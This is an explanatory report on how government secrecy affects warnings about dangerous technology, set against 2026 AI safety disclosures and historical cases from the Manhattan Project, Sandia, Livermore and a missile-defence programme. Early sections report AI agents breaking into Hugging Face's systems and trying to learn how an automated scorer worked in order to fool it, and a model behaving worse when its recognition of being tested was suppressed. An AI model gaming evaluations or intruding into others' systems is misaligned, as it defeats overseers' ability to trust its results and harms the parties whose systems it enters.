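A cleared researcher who says too much could lose her clearance and career, or face prosecution, while one who stays silent about something she could lawfully have said probably suffers nothing. A cautious researcher will therefore stop well short of what the law forbids. How often this happens is hard to measure, because people who decide against speaking don't usually leave a record.

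### What outsiders learned in 2026

AI companies did most of their work in private in 2026, but outsiders still learned a fair amount about its dangers. One regular source was the system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. System cards can contain findings much like the evaluator's. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test.

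A classified project could keep its entire system card secret. For an ordinary commercial model, the government could withhold only the results of its own tests. Even without classification, system cards usually cover the models a company releases, but the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal-only research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

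Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. Classifying OpenAI's tests couldn't have stopped that announcement, because Hugging Face had seen the evidence on its own systems and had not promised the government secrecy. OpenAI took public responsibility on July 21. If the test had been part of a classified project, officials could have forbidden OpenAI's announcement, and the public might have known about the break-in without learning whose agents did it.

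They could also have blocked the two reports of August 26. OpenAI published a 37-page account of what had gone wrong, including its own monitoring failures. It had also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate the agents' behavior. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

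The outsiders' work changed the public explanation of the incident. Media accounts had commonly described the agents as trying to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. One investigator then published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the incident a major warning shot. On a classified project, all three investigators would have needed clearances before they started, and she would have needed to submit her essay for review. The investigators' report came out about six weeks after the intrusion, and obtaining new clearances alone could easily take longer than that.

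Classification would have had much less power over "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that AI company employees published on July 28. They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The statement expressed an opinion about policy and disclosed no test results, and the government can't lawfully classify an opinion merely because cleared people hold it.

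Secrecy law could still have made people more reluctant to sign. Cleared employees might have had to submit the text for review, or wondered whether they had to. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on July 28 by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The list doesn't give their reasons, but it suggests that even without secrecy law, nearly a quarter of the signatories didn't want their names attached to a fairly mild request.

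### Company secrecy

The public record of 2026 had large gaps that classification did not cause. OpenAI set the dates and questions that METR's team could investigate, and could remove any non-public information from the team's report except the general terms of the visit. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. The team said that the public version disclosed any other removal that was important to its conclusions. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents.

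Access on a company's terms can affect what investigators write even when the company deletes nothing. To its credit, METR's team acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and said this had influenced some judgment calls during drafting. The team stood by its conclusions.

Researchers without an invitation have less leverage. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that some AI developers have targeted researchers over their work and that some researchers have been told to redact findings. Employees also face confidentiality agreements. Signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter said these agreements blocked them from voicing concerns to outsiders, according to The Hill.

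Classifying the project would tighten limits the evaluator might already face. At a private company, she might need permission to publish her result and could lose her job for leaking it. But the company could quickly loosen its own restrictions. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit by METR's team, then invited the team back twice in August when questions remained and the data proved incomplete. A company running a classified project would need the government's approval to make those invitations.

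## What happened to the atomic scientists who objected?

In the summer of 1945, some of the scientists in the Manhattan Project, the Army's secret atomic bomb program, tried to keep the United States from dropping the bomb on Japanese cities without warning. Most of them worked at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab) in Chicago. Their petition to President Truman never reached him, and people often cite it as proof that secrecy silences scientists. The documents support only part of that claim, because some of the obstacles they faced had little to do with secrecy law.

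Leo Szilard, the Met Lab's chief physicist, led the effort. In 1939 he had enlisted Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about German nuclear research. That letter led to the Manhattan Project. In March 1945 he obtained another letter from Einstein, urging Roosevelt to hear his ideas for avoiding an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died before receiving it. The Truman White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, a senior adviser to the president and the incoming secretary of state, according to an article by Szilard's biographer William Lanouette in Physics and Society (1999). They met in May, more than two months before Hiroshima. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in Eastern Europe, and Szilard left discouraged, having failed to persuade him.

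### The Franck Report

On June 2, the physicist Arthur Compton briefed Met Lab staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, the group advising Truman on the bomb. The briefing led to "a flurry of activity", according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. The Nobel laureate James Franck chaired a committee of seven Met Lab scientists, including Szilard, that finished a report by June 11.

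*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the bomb could not remain an American secret for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union was unlikely to lack uranium. The committee estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. It warned that an unannounced attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still use it on Japan afterward if its allies and the American public approved.

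The Chicago scientists also thought that if international control looked hopeless, the United States might do better to delay even a demonstration, because the race would start later and the American lead would be longer. They forecast fairly well how soon another country could build a bomb, the question closest to their expertise. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, about four years after the report, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

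Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of the physicists Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* said that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel acknowledged that other scientists disagreed and disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems.

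The panel recommended telling allied governments about the bomb before using it and inviting their ideas on cooperation, according to *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016). On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its view that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

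### What the petition asked for

Szilard began circulating a petition at the start of July. His draft of July 3, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It also compared American air raids on Japanese cities with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed this draft, but Szilard never submitted it, because he rewrote it to win more support.

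In the final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated July 17, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. If that happened, he asked Truman to decide for himself whether to use them, in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". He signed the petition with 69 Met Lab colleagues, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, research assistants and a technician.

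Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter*, told colleagues at other sites that his petition to Truman might have only a small chance of influencing events, but that scientists should go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bomb at that stage of the war. He reminded them that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting, even though protest could have cost those Germans their lives, while the Manhattan Project's scientists risked only the displeasure of some of their superiors.

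At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, 85 people signed amended versions of the petition, and 67 of them signed one calling for a demonstration. Another Oak Ridge version called for the United States to warn Japan convincingly about a new weapon and to share with its allies the responsibility for using it. Some project staff circulated counter-petitions urging immediate use of the weapon to save American soldiers' lives.

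### The Chicago poll

Compton had Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, poll its scientists in July. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
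| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

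Seventy-two percent chose a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender. But only 13 percent wanted to rule out military use altogether, and it is unclear what the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", meant. It could have meant exploding a bomb over open country or destroying a military base, so someone who wanted to spare Japanese lives and someone who wanted to bomb a naval port could both have voted for it.

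Lanouette writes in *Physics and Society* that Groves had the poll distributed to discredit the petition, and that the support for Szilard's ideas surprised the Army. He dates the vote to July 12, four days before the first atomic test. Daniels's memo gives "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday and July 12 a Thursday, so Lanouette's date is probably right. The poll became public well before the petition did. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Chicago scientists had founded after the war, printed the results in February 1948, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008).

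### Why nobody circulated it at Los Alamos

Szilard asked his friend Edward Teller to seek signatures at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, refused. He didn't think anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and he thought using the bomb in combat might help convince the public that the next war would be fatal. He also argued that the "accident" of having invented the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide its use. He wrote that the public should decide, so the cause worth pursuing was lifting the secrecy about the broad issues.

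Decades later Teller gave a different reason for not circulating the petition. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) quotes an interview in which he said that Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in. Both explanations can be true, but the later one shifts some blame to Oppenheimer. In either case, the classification rules didn't stop Teller; he was persuaded that he shouldn't circulate the petition, or his director discouraged him. Oppenheimer had meanwhile given officials his own advice on using the bomb, as a member of the scientific panel.

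### Two weeks in the chain of command

On July 7 the Army told Szilard that General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, had no objection to the petition, provided that Szilard classified it Secret and sent it through official channels. At Oak Ridge, however, military authorities stopped people from circulating it. They argued that it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. Their argument had some merit, since a list of scientists urging the president not to use atomic bombs would have been useful to a spy.

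Szilard gave the final petition to Compton on or soon after July 17. Groves and Compton spent a week negotiating how to forward it, and it went to Groves's assistant, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on July 24. Nichols kept it until July 30, when he sent it by courier to Groves at the Pentagon. According to Lanouette, Groves forwarded it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, on July 31, six days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates that last step to August and says that Stimson's assistant filed the petition as Secret without passing it to Stimson or Truman.

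### What Groves did about Szilard

Groves was investigating Szilard while the petition was circulating. In his cover letter, dated July 4, Szilard wrote that the scientists had little to fear. That same day, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in 1943. If Szilard had revealed secrets then, Groves might have been able to use the conversation to charge him under the Espionage Act.

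Lindemann's reply didn't help Groves find evidence against Szilard. In their letters (1945), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, Lindemann remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to discuss a point arising from his and Lindemann's earlier work at Oxford because he now worked for the American government. He had complained that the project took compartmentalization too far, and had repeatedly raised his fear of an arms race.

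Army intelligence officers gave Groves copies of the petition and lists of its signers on July 8. The next day censors gave him copies of the letters between Szilard and Teller, and an officer warned that Szilard might try to get scientists to stop work. On July 17 Nichols asked Groves, "Why not get rid of the lion?" Groves answered that they couldn't do that "at this time". So far as the record shows, he never charged Szilard with anything.

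The signers may have faced worse consequences. After the war, someone compiled two lists that divided them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition by Szilard and his colleagues from the National Archives, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers could continue in weapons work, because they either couldn't get clearances or objected to the work on moral grounds. It doesn't say how many were in each group. Dannen's reading is plausible, but the lists don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

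### How the Army kept it secret after the war

Hiroshima removed the main security argument against publishing Szilard's petition, because the bomb's existence was now public. Szilard began trying to publish it the same day. On August 16 an Army intelligence officer agreed that the petition could be declassified. Szilard offered it to the journal *Science* and asked Truman's secretary to approve its release, but Groves intervened before Truman decided and had the petition classified Secret. Nichols wrote to Szilard that Japan's surrender had not changed the limits on disclosure and that the Espionage Act still applied.

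Szilard mentioned the petition in a speech in December 1945. According to Lanouette, the first printed description of it appeared in Compton's memoirs in 1956. The government began declassifying it in 1957 and had released all the versions and related letters by 1961. The anthology *The Atomic Age* printed the complete petition for the first time in 1963, 18 years after the scientists signed it.

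The Franck Report came out sooner, but with cuts. Eugene Rabinowitch, a co-author, asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it that May. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares that version with an archival copy. Some of the censors' changes had a conceivable technical reason. They changed "million" to "thousand" in the phrase "a million times more destructive", perhaps because readers could have inferred a hydrogen bomb from the larger number. They also deleted mentions of thorium, a possible source of bomb fuel that Groves had been secretly trying to buy up.

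Other cuts were purely political. The censors removed a statement that the way the United States first revealed its nuclear weapons might be of fateful importance, and the report's closing plea to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range national policy. They inked out one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could read it only after finding an original in the National Archives in 2014. It expressed the fear that early, unannounced use might cause other nations to see the United States as a "nascent Germany", though he wasn't certain of the word "nascent".

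Wellerstein suspects that the censors made these cuts because Washington was then debating who should control atomic energy. He infers this from their timing and content, and it's hard to think of a better explanation. The deletions are stronger evidence that secrecy suppressed dissent than anything that happened to the petition before Hiroshima. The current ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment might not have prevented them.

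### How much of this did secrecy cause?

Compton, Nichols and Groves could have held the petition for the same two weeks even if it had been an unclassified wartime letter from civilian employees to the president, as long as the Army still insisted on official channels. Neither that delay nor Oppenheimer's discouragement of Teller required a secrecy law.

Secrecy left Szilard no lawful way around those officials. He couldn't take the petition to a newspaper, and most members of Congress didn't know the bomb existed. Compartmentalization also reduced the number of possible signers, since many Manhattan Project workers didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. The scientists' experience after the war suggests how much a public audience would have helped. On September 9, 1945, Franck and 64 other Chicago faculty members signed a petition asking Truman to share atomic secrets with other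 nations as a step toward international control. Newspapers reported it widely the next day, and Stimson soon argued for a similar approach in the cabinet.

Szilard also finished the petition late, the day after the first atomic test. On July 25 the Army ordered its air forces to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about August 3. Before that order, a courier could have taken the petition to Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany, but only if someone in the chain of command had wanted the president to see it quickly.

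Szilard said he hoped his petition would put scientists on record more than sway Truman. Classification did the most damage to that purpose, because the government kept the petition from the public until after the debates it was meant to influence.

### Would Truman have decided otherwise?

The scientists' objections probably would not have changed Truman's decision to use the bomb. By late July, his Interim Committee had considered the question twice, with advice from four of the project's leading scientists, and Byrnes had rejected Szilard's argument. Truman had also begun to see the bomb's diplomatic value. Stimson's diary, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note*, records Churchill's impression that Truman was "much fortified" in his dealings with the Soviets after reading Groves's account of the test.

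Truman could also have argued that he had met the petition's first condition. The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on July 26, and Japan did not accept them before the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard could have replied that the terms lacked the detail he had asked for, because they did not say whether the emperor could keep his throne. That was the only condition Japan attached when it accepted the declaration on August 10.

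There is some evidence that moral arguments could move Truman. After the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered the military not to ship a third bomb, saying he didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids". But by then he had reports of two destroyed cities and an offer of surrender, neither of which he would have had when reading a petition in July.

Japan's surrender doesn't settle whether the scientists were right. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that many historians give much of the credit for the surrender to the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria, which began on August 9.

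### The limits of the comparison with AI

Szilard's petition was about whether to use the atomic bomb. Nobody disputed what the bomb would do to a city, and the signers didn't claim to know of any technical finding that their superiors had missed. Oppenheimer's argument that physicists had no special standing in politics was therefore reasonable, even if he applied it selectively.

His argument is much weaker against the evaluator whose model skips safety checks when it seems unobserved. She is better placed than a general or a president to judge whether the model does that. Her superiors would have to dispute her evidence, and she would need another experiment more than 70 signatures. The petition is therefore little evidence of how a secret program would treat a technical warning. The danger of an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge is a closer historical comparison.

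Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the missiles could kill millions within the hour. The head of an AI company also makes a consequential choice when releasing a model, but Gibbons points out that the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility.

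Szilard had to persuade one president about one decision, while a researcher worried about an AI project might have to object to a training run in March, an internal deployment in May and a public release in July, each with a different person in charge. That gives her more chances to be heard, but at each stage someone can tell her that the important decision comes later.

When the atomic scientists objected in 1945, the public knew nothing about the bomb. Today, millions of people already use advanced AI models, and AI company employees could sign "Pacing the Frontier" without revealing a secret.

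The Army's control of the petition is a closer parallel to classified AI work. Groves ran the program the scientists were questioning, and he could influence when their petition was forwarded, see who had signed it and have it classified after the war. The director of a classified AI project could have much the same powers, unless staff could raise concerns with someone outside the director's chain of command. Signing a petition in such a project would be riskier than it was for the anonymous signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", because a petition sent through official channels reveals its signatories to the people it criticizes.

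## What happened to technical warnings inside secret programs?

The Army stopped people from circulating Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge, but it acted on a warning about physics there. Workers at the Tennessee plants were handling enriched uranium in ways that could have killed them, and secrecy had kept them from finding out.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge plants separated uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. The metal's name was so secret that William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in October 1943, could call it only "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview* (2006). Senior managers knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work. Scientists at Los Alamos did know, and Oppenheimer had insisted that they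 be free to discuss problems with one another. In return, the Army let information into Los Alamos but generally not out.

The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger while trying to solve a different problem. Oak Ridge staff kept making mistakes when they measured how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos hadn't helped. Segrè insisted on going to see for himself, and eventually went despite the Army's objection that its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place. Feynman recounts in *Los Alamos From Below* that Segrè saw workers wheeling out a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they saw no reason not to, he asked whether it would explode.

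The Army had considered the risk but missed part of the physics. It knew that a bomb needed roughly 20 kilograms of enriched uranium and that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. Feynman recalled that a chain reaction in water might need only a hundredth as much material. Radiation from such a reaction could have killed anyone standing nearby, though the reaction would not have destroyed Oak Ridge the way a bomb would.

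Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would accumulate, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be kept together. One group worked on solutions, and Richard Feynman's worked on dry powder in boxes. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room, but not the boxes stacked against the other side of the same wall. The fairly simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes farther apart.

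The colonel in charge at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman thought people couldn't follow such rules reliably unless they understood them. Oppenheimer had told him what to say if he met resistance, so Feynman told the colonel that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and began redesigning the plant.

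Feynman's story is a polished recollection in which he comes off rather well, and he doesn't date either visit. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History supports the outline, also crediting him with helping Oak Ridge's engineers calculate how to store material safely. But ignorance of the danger may have been less widespread than he remembered. Designers of the gaseous-diffusion plant, one of several at Oak Ridge, seem to have recognized the risk of an unwanted reaction early on and guarded against it as well as they could.

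Enriched uranium was dangerous even for people who knew the physics. *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history, describes a test in which experts slowly let water into a container of enriched uranium to find out when flooding would become dangerous. The reaction started sooner than they expected. One man lost a little hair, and the material stayed too radioactive to use for several days. Unlike the Oak Ridge workers, these experts knew enough to ask when flooding would become dangerous and to watch the water level.

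### Bombs in a fire

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946, according to *Security Classification of Information*. By the 1970s, the category covered a dispute among people who all had access to the relevant secrets.

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the switches and wiring that arm and fire them. In 1968 the government required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Sandia engineers came to doubt that the older weapons met the accident limit. In a fire, charred circuit boards could conduct electricity around a weapon's safety switches and into its detonators.

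Robert Peurifoy, who led weapon development at Sandia, wanted the government to refit those weapons or retire them. His engineers already had a safer design. It surrounds the firing system with a barrier against stray electricity. Current can pass through the barrier only by way of "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a particular coded signal. The firing system also contains "weak links", essential parts that fail in heat before the strong links do. A weapon caught in a fire should therefore disable itself.

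In 1974 Sandia formally urged the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of weapons development, to refit or withdraw the riskiest bombs and missiles. The military began receiving new weapons with the safer design in 1977, but it kept many of the older ones, including some on fully fueled bombers that were ready for takeoff.

Officials had reasons to resist a faster change. Refits cost money and took weapons out of service, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Peurifoy answered that luck had contributed to that record. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

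Peurifoy's warning reached the people who could act on it, but classification kept it from most of the people who might have pressed them to act. He couldn't lawfully take the technical argument to a newspaper or to the towns around the bases, and few members of Congress knew enough to ask about it.

The dispute became public in the spring of 1990, after the weapons laboratories recommended keeping the short-range SRAM-A missile off bombers on alert and urgently modifying nuclear artillery shells in Europe. That May, Energy Department officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee that several types of warhead had had problems that could cause them to burst open and scatter radioactive debris, but that all the weapons were now safe. Testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems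 Cited* (1990).

The House Armed Services Committee appointed its own panel of three senior physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford. All three could examine the secret designs, but none worked for the officials whose judgment was in question. By the time they reported in December, 16 years after Sandia's 1974 warning, the government had temporarily taken the SRAM-A off alert bombers. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), the published extract from their report, describes the steps then under way as meant to reduce the risk of accidents that could scatter dangerous amounts of plutonium or "even generate a nuclear yield".

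The warning eventually worked, partly because the end of the Cold War let the government retire old weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, concludes that retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. The politics had also become more favorable, because opponents of a nuclear test ban were citing safety problems as a reason to keep testing. By 1990, the engineers' evidence was therefore useful to some powerful people who might once have preferred not to hear it.

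### The letters Livermore did not send

In 1987, John Foster, one of the three physicists on Drell's panel, had examined a different kind of warning from Roy Woodruff, a senior manager at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Woodruff alleged that two colleagues had oversold a secret weapon to the White House and that the laboratory's director had stopped him from correcting them in writing.

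The weapon was the X-ray laser, part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative against Soviet missiles. A nuclear explosion in space would power laser beams that destroyed the missiles in flight. Livermore had begun testing the idea in underground nuclear explosions. Woodruff oversaw the work. Its best-known advocate was the physicist Edward Teller, who had declined to circulate Szilard's petition at Los Alamos.

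In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that test measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement" and explain that many physics questions remained open. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, said he preferred that the letter not be sent, and Woodruff didn't send it.

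A year later Teller went further, writing to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that a single laser module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force. This version of the weapon, Super-Excalibur, was mainly a theoretical concept, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted another letter, judging such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it.

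The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, investigated, and its *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) complicates Woodruff's story. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misread him. Batzel accepted the technical comments in Woodruff's letter to Nitze but objected that it also discussed funding, which he said should go through the Energy Department, and he suggested that Woodruff make the point in person. Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours and also met Keyworth, but he left Nitze nothing in writing. He told GAO that he never got to present his views to the national security adviser or the CIA director, who had also heard the optimistic claims.

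GAO also found that Woodruff and Livermore's official program had made claims similar to most of those he criticized. In a January 1984 memo to Keyworth and others, Woodruff described two of the three measurements as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists familiar with the program disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate and how close a result had to be to the prediction to count as quantitative agreement.

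This weakens Woodruff's charge but doesn't clear Teller. GAO used the laboratory's official statements for comparison without checking whether they were correct. If Teller and the laboratory were both too optimistic, GAO's method would have shown them agreeing. GAO did find that Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, had briefed the CIA director using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. When a congressman asked Batzel in 1986, he testified that no data supported the claim about the Soviet missile force.

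Secrecy law allowed Woodruff to send his letters, because the recipients were authorized to read them, but his director, Batzel, stopped him by saying he preferred that they not be sent. Once Batzel had objected, classification left Woodruff with nowhere else to take a technical correction, and it kept independent physicists from settling the argument. Classification also removed important details from GAO's published report. Where Teller and Woodruff disagreed about when the laser might work, the auditors had to replace the dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so readers can't tell how far apart the two men's estimates were.

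Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance in April 1987. The dispute reached the press that October, nearly four years after the first unsent letter. In the grievance, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), he accused Teller and Wood of giving "the nation’s highest policy makers" incorrect information. He said the laboratory had relegated him to entry-level status (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*). The University of California, which ran Livermore, promised him a "suitable" job. He still put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable, and said he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

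The Energy Department had asked two physicists to investigate: Foster, a former director of Livermore, and George Dacey, a former president of Sandia. They concluded that Teller and Wood had presented their own views, not the laboratory's. Foster reported that the officials they briefed didn't feel misled. Dacey judged that Batzel had acted within his authority as a manager, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing. A written record matters in a secret program because officials who take over later can read it even though they missed the briefings.

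Woodruff's supporters rejected GAO's account. Representative Pete Stark of California led an effort to make the agency retract its report, but GAO stood by it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). A House subcommittee was still investigating the blocked letters that September, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The government abandoned the X-ray laser in the early 1990s without building a working weapon.

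The hypothetical AI evaluator whose manager disputes her test results has a problem much like Woodruff's. Her manager could sincerely tell her that the project's leaders already know how to interpret the optimists' claims.

### A missile test and a letter classified too late

Nira Schwartz had much less standing than Woodruff. TRW, a defense contractor, hired her as a senior engineer in September 1995, according to GAO. One of her projects was software for a "kill vehicle", a device meant to destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it in space. An attacker can release decoys alongside the warhead, so the software had to tell the warhead from the decoys. Schwartz concluded that it couldn't do so reliably and that TRW was misrepresenting its performance. TRW fired her after about six months.

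In 1996 she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue companies for defrauding the government. Such lawsuits begin under seal, and her allegations weren't widely known until March 2000. The Justice Department decided not to join the lawsuit, and a judge eventually dismissed it after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of court on national-security grounds.

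By then the dispute also covered a flight test in June 1997, more than a year after she left. TRW and Boeing, the main contractor, reported that the test had met its primary objectives despite some sensor abnormalities. The Pentagon's project office relied on Boeing to oversee TRW's work, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002). So the company that first judged TRW's software was also trying to sell the government the kill vehicle containing it.

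GAO investigated at the request of two members of Congress. It found no fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. It did not conclude whether the test had failed, but pointed out flaws and questioned the favorable reviews, according to Fox News' *GAO*. TRW considered itself cleared and noted that three other government agencies, including the FBI, had dismissed the same charges. The Pentagon called the report irrelevant because it had since chosen a competing kill vehicle from Raytheon.

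TRW also argued that Schwartz lacked the clearance to see critical data about the program. That could well explain an honest mistake. But a company can make the same argument against almost any employee in a compartmented program, and outsiders can't judge whether the data she hadn't seen would have answered her criticism.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up the criticism from outside the program. In May 2000 he wrote to John Podesta, the White House chief of staff. He argued that the 1997 data showed the kill vehicle couldn't distinguish warheads from decoys, and that the Pentagon and its contractors had concealed this. He relied on documents from Schwartz's case that the government had released as unclassified. Newspapers reported the letter within days. The Pentagon then classified it less than two weeks after Postol sent it; officials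 said it contained secret information.

Postol's warning had already reached the White House and the public, so classification mostly affected the response to it. Officials with clearances could no longer discuss the letter's details openly, even to rebut them. In 2001 the Pentagon pressed MIT to retrieve the underlying report from Postol, who accused the Pentagon of trying to silence him.

The executive order in force in 2000 barred officials from reclassifying information that the government had properly declassified and released. The ban didn't cover information released by mistake, and the Pentagon maintained that the earlier release had not been proper. A reader who sees "unclassified" on a document has no good way to check whether it was properly released.

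Obama's later order gives officials more freedom. An agency head may reclassify properly released information by a written decision about each document, if doing so would prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. The agency must also be reasonably able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. It would be hard to argue that an agency could recover a letter newspapers had already reported, but easier to argue this for a finding a researcher had sent to three colleagues.

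### Why some warnings worked

The warnings at Oak Ridge and Sandia were the clearest successes, though the first probably took weeks or months to succeed and the second took 16 years. In both cases the person giving the warning had a laboratory's support. Feynman had only just finished his doctorate, but he could speak for Los Alamos, whose cooperation the Army needed. Peurifoy had Sandia's formal recommendation behind him, and in 1990 the laboratory directors contradicted the Energy Department's reassurances in front of senators.

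They also proposed remedies that let the program continue. Cadmium and wider spacing cost the Army little. Refitting thousands of weapons would have cost far more, which may be one reason Sandia waited so long. Woodruff and Schwartz, by contrast, disputed claims that helped justify a program's funding, and an engineering fix could not have resolved that dispute.

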